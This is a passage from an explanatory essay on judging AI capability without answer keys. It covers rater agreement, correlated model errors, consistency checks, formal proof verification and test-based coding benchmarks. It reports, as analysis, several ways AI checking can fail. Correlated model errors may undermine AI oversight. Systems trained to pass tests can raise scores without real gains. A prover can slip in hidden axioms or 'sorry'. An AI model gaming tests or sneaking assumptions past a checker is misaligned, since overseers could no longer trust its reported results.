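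Even when the clocks' noise is independent, the three-cornered hat measures stability, not accuracy. If one clock always runs fast by the same amount, that error adds nothing to the variance, and an offset common to all three clocks cancels out of every difference.

### What a new definition requires

As with the kilogram, metrologists have set conditions for redefining the second. According to Senaviratne, two of them are that laboratories must validate uncertainty budgets at about 2 parts in 10¹⁸, and that independent measurements of frequency ratios must agree at an uncertainty of about 5 parts in 10¹⁸.

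Optical clocks also have to contribute regularly to International Atomic Time, the time scale that BIPM calculates from clocks around the world. Paris Observatory's *Optical clocks steering TAI* reports that a strontium clock in Paris did this from April 2025 to April 2026, with a total uncertainty of about 200 parts. This figure is so high largely because calibrating a time scale in seconds requires strontium's frequency in hertz, which nobody can know more accurately than caesium clocks allow.

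Metrologists also have to choose an atom, and several are almost equally good. The estimated uncertainties are 0.92 parts for the strontium clock in Shanghai, 1.3 for the ytterbium clock in Wuhan, 1.6 for PTB's aluminium ion and 2.2 for NPL's ytterbium ion. In September 2026 another group published results from a lutetium clock. Live Science's *Physicists unveil the most accurate atomic clock ever* describes them as a 41% improvement on the previous record. A different atom may soon overtake whichever one metrologists choose.

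*Properties of a definition of the SI second* (2025) examines the alternative, a definition based on several atoms. Such a definition could fix a weighted geometric mean of their frequencies. For three atoms with frequencies f₁, f₂ and f₃, and weights p, q and r that add up to 1, it would set

f₁ᵖ × f₂^q × f₃ʳ = N hertz

where N is a fixed number. Suppose an undetected effect made every strontium clock run 90 parts fast. If strontium alone defined the second, laboratories would produce seconds that were 90 parts too short. If strontium were one of three equally weighted atoms, a laboratory that ran all three clocks would be wrong by only 30 parts.

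The weighted set is more complicated to use, because a laboratory with only one clock would need a recommended frequency for its atom and would have to include the uncertainty of that frequency in its own total uncertainty.

The General Conference met in Versailles on 13–15 October 2026 and discussed redefining the second (Luo, 2026, *国际计量大会决定取消闰秒*). In its January draft resolution, BIPM had noted that metrologists had not agreed on whether to use one atom or several, or on which atoms to choose. It added that some mandatory criteria were unmet but that laboratories could realistically meet them by 2030. In the adopted resolution, quoted by Hou and colleagues, the conference acknowledged "noticeable inconsistencies in some comparisons of optical frequency standards" and kept the plan to present a proposal at its next meeting, in 2030.

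The delay is sensible because the gap of about 100 parts between Boulder's two strontium results is as large as the uncertainty of the caesium clocks that a new definition is meant to improve on.

### What would change, and what already has

Few people would notice a new second, because metrologists would match it to the old one as closely as they could measure. If strontium alone defined the second, the main change would be that its frequency became exact, while caesium's 9,192,631,770 Hz became a measured value, uncertain by about a millionth of a hertz. Strontium clocks could then measure time in seconds without caesium's uncertainty.

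AIST points out that other units, including the metre and the kilogram, also depend on the second. A more accurate second would not noticeably improve the kilogram for now, because the best experiments that realize the kilogram are uncertain by about 10 parts in 10⁹, a hundred million times the uncertainty of a caesium fountain.

Physicists recognised the better clocks without waiting for a new definition of the second. The current definition, which is based on caesium, limits how accurately anyone can state strontium's frequency in hertz, but not how closely a strontium clock can match the frequency of undisturbed strontium atoms. Physicists can investigate that match by disturbing the clock and by comparing it with other optical clocks, and caesium's uncertainty affects neither test. BIPM's draft resolution therefore credits the best optical clocks with up to 100 times the accuracy that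 the current definition allows, even though it leaves that definition in force.

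## What can agreement and contradiction show when there is no answer key?

Physicists use a method called the three-cornered hat, in which they compare three clocks in pairs to work out how noisy each one is. A similar calculation gives the accuracy of three people or AI systems that answer the same yes/no questions, even if nobody knows the right answers.

### Accuracy from agreement

Let a₁ be the first rater's true accuracy and let b₁ = 2a₁ − 1, so b is 1 for a rater who is always right and 0 for one who guesses. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, this happens on a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) of the questions. Doubling that rate and subtracting 1 gives a simple product:

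c₁₂ = 2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = b₁b₂

Three raters give three such equations, which we can solve for each rater:

b₁ = √(c₁₂c₁₃/c₂₃)

Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 86% of the questions, 1 and 3 on 77%, and 2 and 3 on 74%. The values of c are 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48, so b₁ = √(0.72 × 0.54/0.48) = 0.9, and rater 1's accuracy is 95%. The same calculation gives 90% for rater 2 and 80% for rater 3. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the algebra is the same as for the clocks.

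Estimating raters' accuracy from how often they agree loses little precision. With 1,000 questions, the first rater's accuracy has a standard uncertainty of about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.7 with a flawless answer key. The method does require an outside assumption that the raters are better than chance, because three raters with accuracies of 5%, 10% and 20% would agree at the same rates as three with accuracies of 95%, 90% and 80%.

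Independence is a much bigger assumption. Suppose raters 1 and 2 are copies of each other, both 80% accurate, and rater 3 is independent and 90% accurate. The copies always agree, and each agrees with rater 3 on 74% of the questions. The formula then gives an accuracy of 100% for each copy and 74% for rater 3, so it ranks the most accurate rater last.

The formula can overstate accuracy even when no rater copies another. Suppose half the questions are easy and everyone gets them right, while the other half are hard and each rater gets 60% of them right, independently of the others. Each rater's true accuracy is 80%, but every pair agrees on 76% of the questions, so the formula gives 86%. A fourth rater makes a check possible, because c₁₂c₃₄, c₁₃c₂₄ and c₁₄c₂₃ should all be equal if errors are independent. This check would expose a pair of copies but not the effect of the hard questions, which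 is the same for every pair, so all four raters would pass with accuracy estimates six points too high.

Statisticians have used such methods in medicine for decades. Dawid and Skene (1979) described a procedure for estimating how often each of several doctors was wrong when assessing the same patients. It starts from a rough guess at the right answers, such as the majority vote. It then estimates how often each doctor makes each kind of mistake, uses those rates to reweight the votes, and repeats until the estimates stabilize. This is much like the epistemic iteration that Chang described for thermometers.

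Hui and Walter (1980) showed that two diagnostic tests are enough if doctors give both to two groups of patients with different rates of the disease. Each group supplies three figures: the shares of patients who test positive on both tests, on only the first, and on only the second. That gives six figures for six unknowns: each test's false positive and false negative rates, and the share of sick patients in each group. Both methods assume that the errors are independent given the patient's true condition.

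### Certifying a system as better than people

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) uses agreement to show that a system is more accurate than the average person who labelled its test. It does this by setting an upper limit on the people's accuracy and a lower limit on the system's.

The upper limit comes from how often people agree with each other. Two independent annotators who are each right 90% of the time are both right on 81% of the questions, so they must agree on at least 81%. If they agree on exactly 81%, their accuracy is therefore at most √0.81, or 90%. For a larger group, the rule is

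average human accuracy ≤ √(average agreement over all pairs)

The proof assumes that when one annotator is right, another is at least as likely to be right as usual. Mistakes that annotators share only make the system harder to certify, because they increase agreement and so raise the limit. The strict version of the rule also pairs each annotator with themselves, at 100% agreement, which makes the limit looser. Leaving out those pairs gives a tighter but only approximate limit.

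The lower limit on the system's accuracy is its score against the people's combined label. This limit is valid if, where that label is wrong, the system is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. On yes/no questions, the system must be right on more than half of the questions where the combined label is wrong. Of the two hypothetical systems compared earlier, the newer one met this condition, so its score was a valid lower limit. The older one did not, and its score was higher than its true accuracy.

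Xu and colleagues checked both assumptions on artificial tasks with known answers, in which ten online workers picked the most common colour or shape in each of 100 images. The assumptions held, though fairly narrowly for the weaker model on the shape task. Where the workers were wrong, that model was right 58% of the time.

Xu and colleagues then turned to published language tests. In one, SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and five people had labelled each of 10,000 test items. The upper limit on average human accuracy was 90.4% by the strict rule and 87.9% by the approximate one. SemBERT, a language model from 2020, matched the combined label on 91.9% of the items. Using the approximate limit, they were 99.99% confident that SemBERT was better than the average annotator, but with the strict limit their formula gives only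 about 70%. On a test of whether film reviews are positive or negative, the best model also passed both limits, but with 1,821 items the confidence was just 62%.

I would worry most about the second assumption.

These models had learned from labels that similar annotators produced, so they may have learned the annotators' mistakes too. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of trusted answers as a check. Even a sound certificate is of little use for measuring later gains, because errors in the combined label still cap the score. The certificate could show that the system is better than people, but not how much better.

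### Experts who can only rule answers out

A heart specialist who doesn't know what is wrong with a patient may still be sure that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a system's accuracy from such judgements.

Take a question with K possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. The organisers pick one of the answers at random and ask the relevant specialist whether it is correct. When the specialist says no, the organisers check whether the system chose that answer. Let q be the share of these questions on which the system avoided the rejected answer. Its accuracy is then

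A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options, a wrong answer from the system has a one in three chance of being the option the specialist rejected. If the system picks the rejected option on 5% of the questions, it is wrong on about 15%, so its accuracy is about 85%. The formula gives the same result: 3 × 0.95 − 2 = 0.85.

Each rejection carries less information than a full answer, so at an accuracy of 85%, the organisers would need about 3,350 rejections to match the precision of 1,000 correct answers. But no specialist has to be able to solve the whole problem. Yin and colleagues report that the method worked for language models on medical and financial questions, and that they could use the estimates to improve an AI agent.

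The estimate is sensitive to specialists' mistakes. Suppose 1% of the rejected answers were actually correct, and that these mistakes were unrelated to the system's. A system that is 97% accurate would appear to be 94.1% accurate, and an improved version that is 99% accurate would appear to be 96.0% accurate. Both estimates are about three points too low, but the measured gain is 1.9 points, close to the true gain of 2. The method also needs a complete list of possible answers, and there is no such list for a question like how to design a bridge.

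### How often models make the same mistake

Using AI systems as the raters would be much cheaper than hiring people, but their errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers from over 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

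Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculates how many independent votes such a panel is worth. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the effective number is

k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

Kohli gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 SNLI-style items. The average correlation between the models was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and a panel with that correlation would be worth at most 2.6, however large it was. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The Dawid–Skene procedure was less accurate than a simple majority vote (70.7% compared with 72.0%).

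Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth about twice as many independent votes as panels of models. But this test treated whatever most of 100 people had chosen as the right answer, so any mistake that most people share counted as correct. The overlap between models was just as large on a separate test with fixed answers, so it does not depend on that choice of standard.

Forecasts avoid the problem of a faulty key because events determine the answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 questions, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of this correlation is harmless. If an event with a 30% chance happens, two forecasters who both correctly said 30% are off by the same 70 percentage points, so even forecasters who always gave the correct probability would have perfectly correlated errors.

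Pairwise figures can also miss failures that a whole group shares. Suppose three raters are each wrong half the time, and every pair's errors are independent. All three might be wrong together on an eighth of the questions, on a quarter of them, or on none. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The answer key may be wrong for some of those 17 problems, in which case a model that solved them correctly would be marked wrong.

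### Does the overlap grow with capability?

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even when the models have different developers and designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend among 130 models, comparing each only with models from other developers. If the trend continued, agreement between models would become weaker evidence that their answers are correct as people lost the ability to check those answers.

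Faulty answer keys could produce part of this trend on their own. Suppose two models make independent errors on four-option questions, and the key is wrong on 5% of the questions. If both models have a true accuracy of 60%, they will give the same answer on 37% of the questions that both appear to get wrong. If both have a true accuracy of 90%, the figure rises to 78%, because on most of those questions both models are right and the key is wrong. The models would seem to share more mistakes as they improved, even though their real mistakes matched only by chance.

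Questions with very few faulty labels give better evidence that models' errors overlap. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used simple statements such as "Fifty-one is larger than fifty-two" and still found a correlation of 0.28 between the models' errors. So the overlap is real, but how fast it grows with capability is much less certain.

Choosing models from different developers helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement was true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between these classifiers' errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both classified as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, because two fairly accurate classifiers will sometimes be wrong together by chance.

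In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) instead chose models whose text was structured differently, as measured by how poorly their responses compressed together. Groups of five models chosen this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups chosen at random.

However, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared ten models on 62 questions and found almost no correlation (0.12) between the two best, a Claude and a Gemini model. In Kohli's larger test, a Claude and a Gemini model had the most strongly correlated errors of any pair, at 0.60. The two studies may have used different model versions and tasks, so a developer who wants independent raters has to measure how strongly they correlate on the task at hand.

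### Answers that cannot all be right

Contradictions are evidence of error whether or not errors are independent. If a system gives a 60% chance that over half of US senators will be women in 2035, and a 55% chance that half or fewer will be, at least one forecast is wrong. Anyone can detect this without waiting until 2035 or having more political knowledge than the system has.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this into a general method. They choose a set of questions whose right answers must satisfy some rule, even though nobody knows those answers, and check whether the system's answers satisfy it.

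Researchers started with chess because chess programs are far stronger than any person. Leela Chess Zero rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game, so the rating should stay the same. Across 200,000 such positions, the rating moved by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In another test, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, but put Black's chance at 0% once that move was played.

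Letting Leela search eight times as many positions before each rating cut the number of failures by a factor of three to almost seven. But a search program designed to find contradictions found up to nine times more large ones than random sampling did, so a low failure rate on random positions is weak evidence about the worst cases. Leela still beats every human despite these contradictions.

Language models did much worse at forecasting. The table shows how often two models from 2023 broke each rule by more than 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1.

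| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise, or only fall, do so over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Forecasts for two related events obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The third rule covers questions such as how many people will have climbed Mount Everest by a given year. The fourth is that two ways of calculating the chance that both A and B happen must give the same result. One multiplies the chance of B by the chance of A given B, and the other multiplies the chance of A by the chance of B given A.

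Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 criminal suspects and asked whether each should get bail. They then made the records better or worse and asked again. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail at first but granted it when the record was worse. Lawyers may disagree about who deserves bail, but few would defend granting it only when the record is worse.

### Why consistency does not prove accuracy

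Contradictions set an upper limit on accuracy. Suppose a system judges 1,000 statements and the negation of each, and accepts both in 100 cases. At least 100 of its 2,000 answers are wrong, so its accuracy is at most 95%. If it never contradicts itself, its accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, because a system that rejected every true statement and accepted every false one would also be perfectly consistent.

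Gorbett and colleagues extended the method to errors that two models share. If both models agree that 61 is less than 72 and also agree that it is more, we know without an answer key that they have accepted the same false statement. But if both agree only that 61 is more than 72, their shared error looks exactly like agreement on the truth. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no analysis of the answers can distinguish shared error from correct agreement without some assumption about which statements are true.

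The share of errors the method catches depends on the models' answering habits. Across 15 models, contradictions revealed between 71% and 98% of the shared errors, depending on the test. But the models tended to say yes to everything, which produces many contradictions. Correcting for that tendency lowered the range to between 30% and 78%.

Developers could also make a system more consistent without making it more accurate. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question first, then answer both together. Violations of the first rule in the table fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations of the rewording rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and those of Bayes' rule from 58.8% to 68.6%. A fall in contradictions is therefore weak evidence of a capability gain if the developer has trained or prompted the system to avoid them.

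### Using disagreement to measure a gain

Shared errors matter less when measuring a gain than when measuring each system's accuracy. Suppose an old and a new version of a system answer 1,000 yes/no questions and disagree on 40 of them. On the other 960, they are either both right or both wrong, so those questions don't affect the difference in their accuracy. The new version can therefore be at most 4 percentage points more accurate on this test, however many errors they share.

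If someone then establishes that the new version is right on 30 of the 40 and the old one on 10, the gain is 2 points. Errors that both versions make don't affect this difference, just as a fault common to two weights doesn't show on a balance. In a key comparison, this means that shared errors go undetected, but here it means that nobody has to find them. Someone still has to settle the 40 disputed questions, which may well be among the hardest on the test.

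## When can an answer be checked by someone who could not have found it?

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check, which makes disputes about them easy to settle. Suppose two systems give different answers about whether 8,051 is prime, and one supplies the factors 83 and 97. A child can confirm them with a single multiplication. Finding them by trying primes in order would take the child 23 divisions, because 83 is the 23rd prime.

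The gap between finding factors and checking them grows quickly with the size of the number. Multiplying two 300-digit primes on paper takes about 90,000 single-digit multiplications, but recovering them from their product by trying primes in order would take more than 10²⁹⁶ divisions. Much better factoring methods exist, but checking the factors takes one multiplication however much work it took to find them.

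A verifier is a procedure that checks an answer without needing to be able to find it. It avoids the problem with answer keys because it only has to be more reliable than the system at checking, and may be useless for everything else.

### Certificates and secret coin flips

Computer scientists call evidence like 83 and 97 a certificate. NP is the class of yes/no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

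The standard example is 3-SAT. Each problem is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the question is whether some choice of true or false for each variable meets every condition. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ choices, or about 10³⁰. Anyone who has a choice that works can prove it by checking each condition. If no choice works, there may be no short proof of that.

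An interactive proof adds questions and chance. Take two networks, each with six points joined by six lines, where one is a hexagon and the other is a pair of separate triangles. A prover asserts that no relabelling of the points would turn one into the other. The verifier can test this as follows:

1. The verifier secretly flips a coin to choose one of the networks.
2. The verifier shuffles the labels on its points and sends the result to the prover.
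3. The prover has to say which network it came from.

If the networks differ, the prover can answer correctly every time. If they were the same network with different labels, the shuffled copy could have come from either, and the prover could only guess. The chance of 20 correct guesses in a row is 1 in 1,048,576. A hexagon is easy to tell from two triangles, but with thousands of points the prover's task could be very hard, while the verifier would still only have to shuffle labels.

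The verifier can mark the answers because the verifier wrote the questions. Huang and colleagues relied on the same advantage when they planted errors in research claims.

In 1990 computer scientists proved that such conversations can settle any question a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. That includes showing that a 3-SAT problem has no solution. *Open No More* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two computer scientists, mentions this theorem, known as IP = PSPACE. The theorem shows that a weak verifier can test a far stronger prover, but only on questions with an exact mathematical form. Proposals for AI systems to debate in front of a weaker judge extend the idea to questions without such a form.

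A verifier can also use random questions to check an ordinary calculation. To test whether C is the product of two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, A and B, the verifier fills a column r with random zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results will differ at least half the time. Each trial takes about 3 million multiplications, so 20 trials take about 60 million, compared with a billion for multiplying the matrices in the usual way, and have less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing an error.

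### How a proof checker works

A mathematical proof is a certificate too, but people make mistakes when they check long ones. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, takes up tens of thousands of pages. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the company Axiom Math found 96 errors in 47 published papers when it translated the proof into a form that a computer can check. All the errors were minor and correctable.

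Axiom used Lean, a language for writing proofs as a series of very basic steps. Lean's core is a small program, the kernel, which accepts a step only if one of a fixed set of logical rules allows it. Given that every multiple of 4 is even, the kernel accepts the step from "12 is a multiple of 4" to "12 is even", but rejects the step from "10 is even" to "10 is a multiple of 4". Other software, a person or an AI system can propose the steps, but only the kernel determines whether they are valid, so nobody has to trust whoever or whatever proposed them.

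In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, published a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spaced. The proof is more than 250,000 pages long, according to Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026). Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that six checking programs accepted it, although nobody can yet explain why the argument works. Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who ran most of the checks, says he doesn't understand the proof but has never been more confident that one was correct.

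### What people still have to trust

The kernel could contain a bug, so people run a proof through several kernels written by different programmers. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes how an outside group did this for a proof that Anthropic released in December. Three kernels, written in C++, Rust and Lean itself, all accepted the proof. To test whether a kernel would reject a proof that broke the rules, the auditors also removed a necessary axiom from the permitted list, and the Rust kernel rejected the proof, as it should.

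Axioms are assumptions that a proof may use without proving them. A dishonest or careless prover could add the conclusion as an axiom, or skip a step with Lean's `sorry` command. Auditors therefore list everything the proof assumes. In this case the list contained only Lean's three standard axioms.

The formal statement of the theorem is harder to check. Every kernel works from the same statement, so if it differs from what the mathematicians meant, checking the proof with six kernels instead of one won't reveal the error. The Computational Complexity post *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) makes the same point, that incorrectly coded theorems are a bigger worry than bugs in Lean.

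Changing one word in a formal statement can determine whether its proof establishes something new. Anthropic's December proof concerns Hilbert spaces, which have lengths and angles. If the formal statement had mentioned only Banach spaces, a broader class, the proof would have established a result mathematicians had known since the 1980s.

Such mistakes are fairly common. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 AI-written papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that 42% came with a complete Lean proof, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 Lean files (13%) did not state the theorem their paper claimed. Earlier that year, Meta announced formal versions of 26 mathematics textbooks, which Quanta Magazine describes as riddled with errors.

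The best protection is a definition that other people wrote and reviewed before the proof existed. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, so Alpöge and Claude could not have adjusted the statement to suit their proof. It also helps if the statement is short. Another result in OpenAI's collection rules out zeros of the Riemann zeta function in part of the region where they might have been. Its proof takes 199 pages, but according to Leech and colleagues its formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition. Someone who knows the subject can read those nine lines even if they could not have found the proof.

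### Three results from late 2026

AI systems settled three well-known problems between October and December 2026. In each case, the part a machine checked differs slightly from the part people have worked through themselves.

| Result | What machines checked | What people re-proved or explained | Outside the machine check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false (October) | The refutation | Simpler proofs appeared within days | OpenAI's exact speed limit |
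| The exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4 (November) | The exponent, for methods that do not use division | The upper bound, but not yet the lower bound | The minimum number of steps for a given size of matrix |
| The invariant subspace problem has a counterexample (December) | The full theorem | A mathematician published a step-by-step explanation | Nothing in the main theorem |

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns how much harder it is to find an answer than to check one. It held that for some fixed c above zero, every method of solving 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps. In OpenAI's algorithm, the exponent is a multiple of n × log log n / √(log n), which eventually falls below cn however small c is. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the company's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound, which still refutes the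 hypothesis. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, compared the Lean statement with the intended result and found the statement correct.

Anthropic independently reached the same result in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which credits the core algorithm to an internal Claude model working without human input. The result also has a Lean proof. According to the publication page, humans understand only "some parts" of the paper. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali then wrote simpler proofs, and a month later Cook (2026) reported another in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

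The proof doesn't make 3-SAT easier to solve in practice. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's fastest version does no better than trying every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with over 39,000 digits. The proof is good evidence that a system can do mathematics, but not that anyone has a more useful 3-SAT program.

The matrix multiplication result also bears on the gap between finding an answer and checking it. The number of operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as a power of n, and many researchers expected the lowest possible power to be 2. In October OpenAI published a method that lowers it to 9/4 (2.25). *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) lists several people who have since re-proved or extended the result, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4*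 (Shpilka, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm. In November OpenAI proved that no method can do better.

The number of steps in the random check described earlier grows as n². Before November, nobody could rule out that multiplying matrices took almost as few steps as checking the product. The new lower bound rules this out, at least when steps are counted as arithmetic operations. The P versus NP problem, whether finding an answer is harder than checking it for NP as a whole, is still open.

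Maier explains that the Lean version leaves out division, which the paper allows. This matters little for the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that division cannot lower it over infinite fields. The Lean version also leaves out the paper's exact minimum for each size of matrix. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports that the group rebuilt the formal proof and ran it successfully through two kernels. Specialists still have to work through the 111-page argument for the lower bound.

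The invariant subspace problem is about operators, which move the points of a space linearly. A rotation about an axis moves most points but leaves the axis where it is, so the axis is an invariant subspace. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. In a five-page paper, Claude constructed an operator that has none, and *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (Antipov, 2026) mentions the paper's length in its headline. The mathematician Cătălin Badea soon published an explanation of the construction.

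In 2023 two mathematicians separately posted papers claiming the opposite of Claude's answer. One was Per Enflo, who had built a counterexample for Banach spaces. A grader using an answer key based on those papers would have marked Claude's answer wrong.

### Open problems as a measure of progress

Nobody has written down the answer to an open problem, so a system can't have memorised it or learned annotators' mistakes, and human ability does not limit the score on it. If the answer comes with a formal proof, a verifier can check it.

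This works only if the problem has not already been solved. The mathematician Terence Tao has tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and Novaknown reports that 14 of them turned out to be in earlier papers. Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that some problems on the main list of Erdős's questions had been solved years before anyone updated their status. An already published proof is still correct, but the system may have remembered it instead of working it out.

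djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, recalls that a few years ago people mocked leading AI models for failing to multiply numbers consistently. In the middle of 2025, the news was that systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. By December 2026, AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. Most of the results in OpenAI's October collection were not counterexamples, which a system might find by brute search. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372, or 21%.

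Going from school contests to open research problems in less than two years is strong evidence of a capability gain, but the number of problems solved is a poor measure of the gain's size because it depends on effort as well as ability. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems and produced results on 372. The company says it fully solved 63% of those 372, or about 6% of all it tried. A developer who used ten times as much computing power on each problem would probably solve more with the same model.

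A problem's fame is also an unreliable measure of its difficulty. Sutherland told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, so some famous problems could have easy solutions that nobody looked for. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, calls the rate of solving problems from existing lists a crude metric.

It can also be hard to tell whether a person or an AI solved a problem. Epoch AI runs a benchmark of open problems and counts one as solved by AI only if the core ideas clearly came from the AI. It declined to count one solution because an author said it would be practically impossible to sharply separate the human and AI reasoning.

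As open problems are solved, fewer remain within reach. If the remaining ones are harder, a better system could solve fewer than its predecessor did, and progress would appear to have slowed. A fairer comparison would give an old and a new version the same unsolved problems at the same time, with the same computing budget, before either could learn the solutions. Any difference in the number of verified proofs would then be due to the systems, though the size of that difference would be uncertain if they solved only a few problems.

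### Programs that pass their tests

Software tests resemble a proof checker, since a computer runs them and nobody has to trust the programmer. But tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try. A program that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year is right about 1996, 2000, 2023 and 2024 but wrong about 1900 and 2100. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, which is too many to test individually, but a proof can cover all of them.

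*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) generated extra tests for SWE-bench, the family of coding benchmarks that includes SWE-bench Verified, and found 345 faulty fixes that the original tests had passed. Correcting the results changed the order of systems on the leaderboards.

People may not want a program even if it works. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers of some of the software projects used in SWE-bench reviewed AI-written fixes. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, even after the researchers adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. The fixes came from 2024 and 2025 systems, so the share may be different for current systems.

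Tests can pass fixes that maintainers would reject, and this affects measured gains as well as individual scores. Suppose an old version of a system passes the tests on 60% of tasks, and maintainers would accept 60% of those fixes. A new version passes on 80%, but maintainers would accept only 45% of those fixes. Both versions produce acceptable fixes on 36% of tasks, so the score rises 20 points with no gain in usable work. Training a system to pass tests could easily produce this pattern.

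Security flaws are easier to verify than good code, because a single input that crashes a program proves it has a bug, but no single input can prove it has none. Anyone can check a reported crash by running the program on that input. METR found that disclosures of software vulnerabilities rose in 2026, and that most of the additional disclosures on two widely used projects, cURL and OpenSSL, credited AI. Running a program can confirm that a flaw exists but not that it matters, and the number of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit grew much more slowly than the number disclosed.

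### Which abilities produce checkable answers

A verifier needs an exact statement of what counts as a right answer and an easy way to test for it. Formal mathematics has both, as do many puzzles and planning problems. For example, anyone can check that a timetable has no clashes, though showing that no shorter timetable exists may be much harder. Programs can be checked this way to the extent that somebody can write down everything they should do, but some requirements, such as being easy for the next programmer to understand, are difficult to state exactly.

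Even in mathematics, a verifier checks only part of the work. A Lean proof establishes that a theorem is true, but not that the theorem was worth proving or that anyone can learn from the proof. Most of OpenAI's October papers were hard to read even for experts, according to the *Document-drop* post, whose author wondered why the company hadn't asked for better write-ups. A system could become much better at proving theorems without explaining them any better, and Lean would still accept its proofs.

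No program can check an essay, a legal opinion or a research plan the way a kernel checks a proof. Proofs that verify a system's gain in mathematics are not evidence that it has improved by a similar amount at these other tasks. Some other kinds of answer can be checked only later, such as a forecast of the next day's weather.

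## Can the world itself serve as the standard?

A weather forecast can be checked against the weather. If a system gives an 80% chance of rain in Leeds tomorrow, whether it rains does not depend on how well people can forecast. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* counts this as an advantage of science in general. Nature may be hard to understand and observations may be noisy, but nature does not try to deceive anyone. People still have to interpret the result, though, and one wet day shows very little about whether 80% was a good forecast.

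### Scoring a probability

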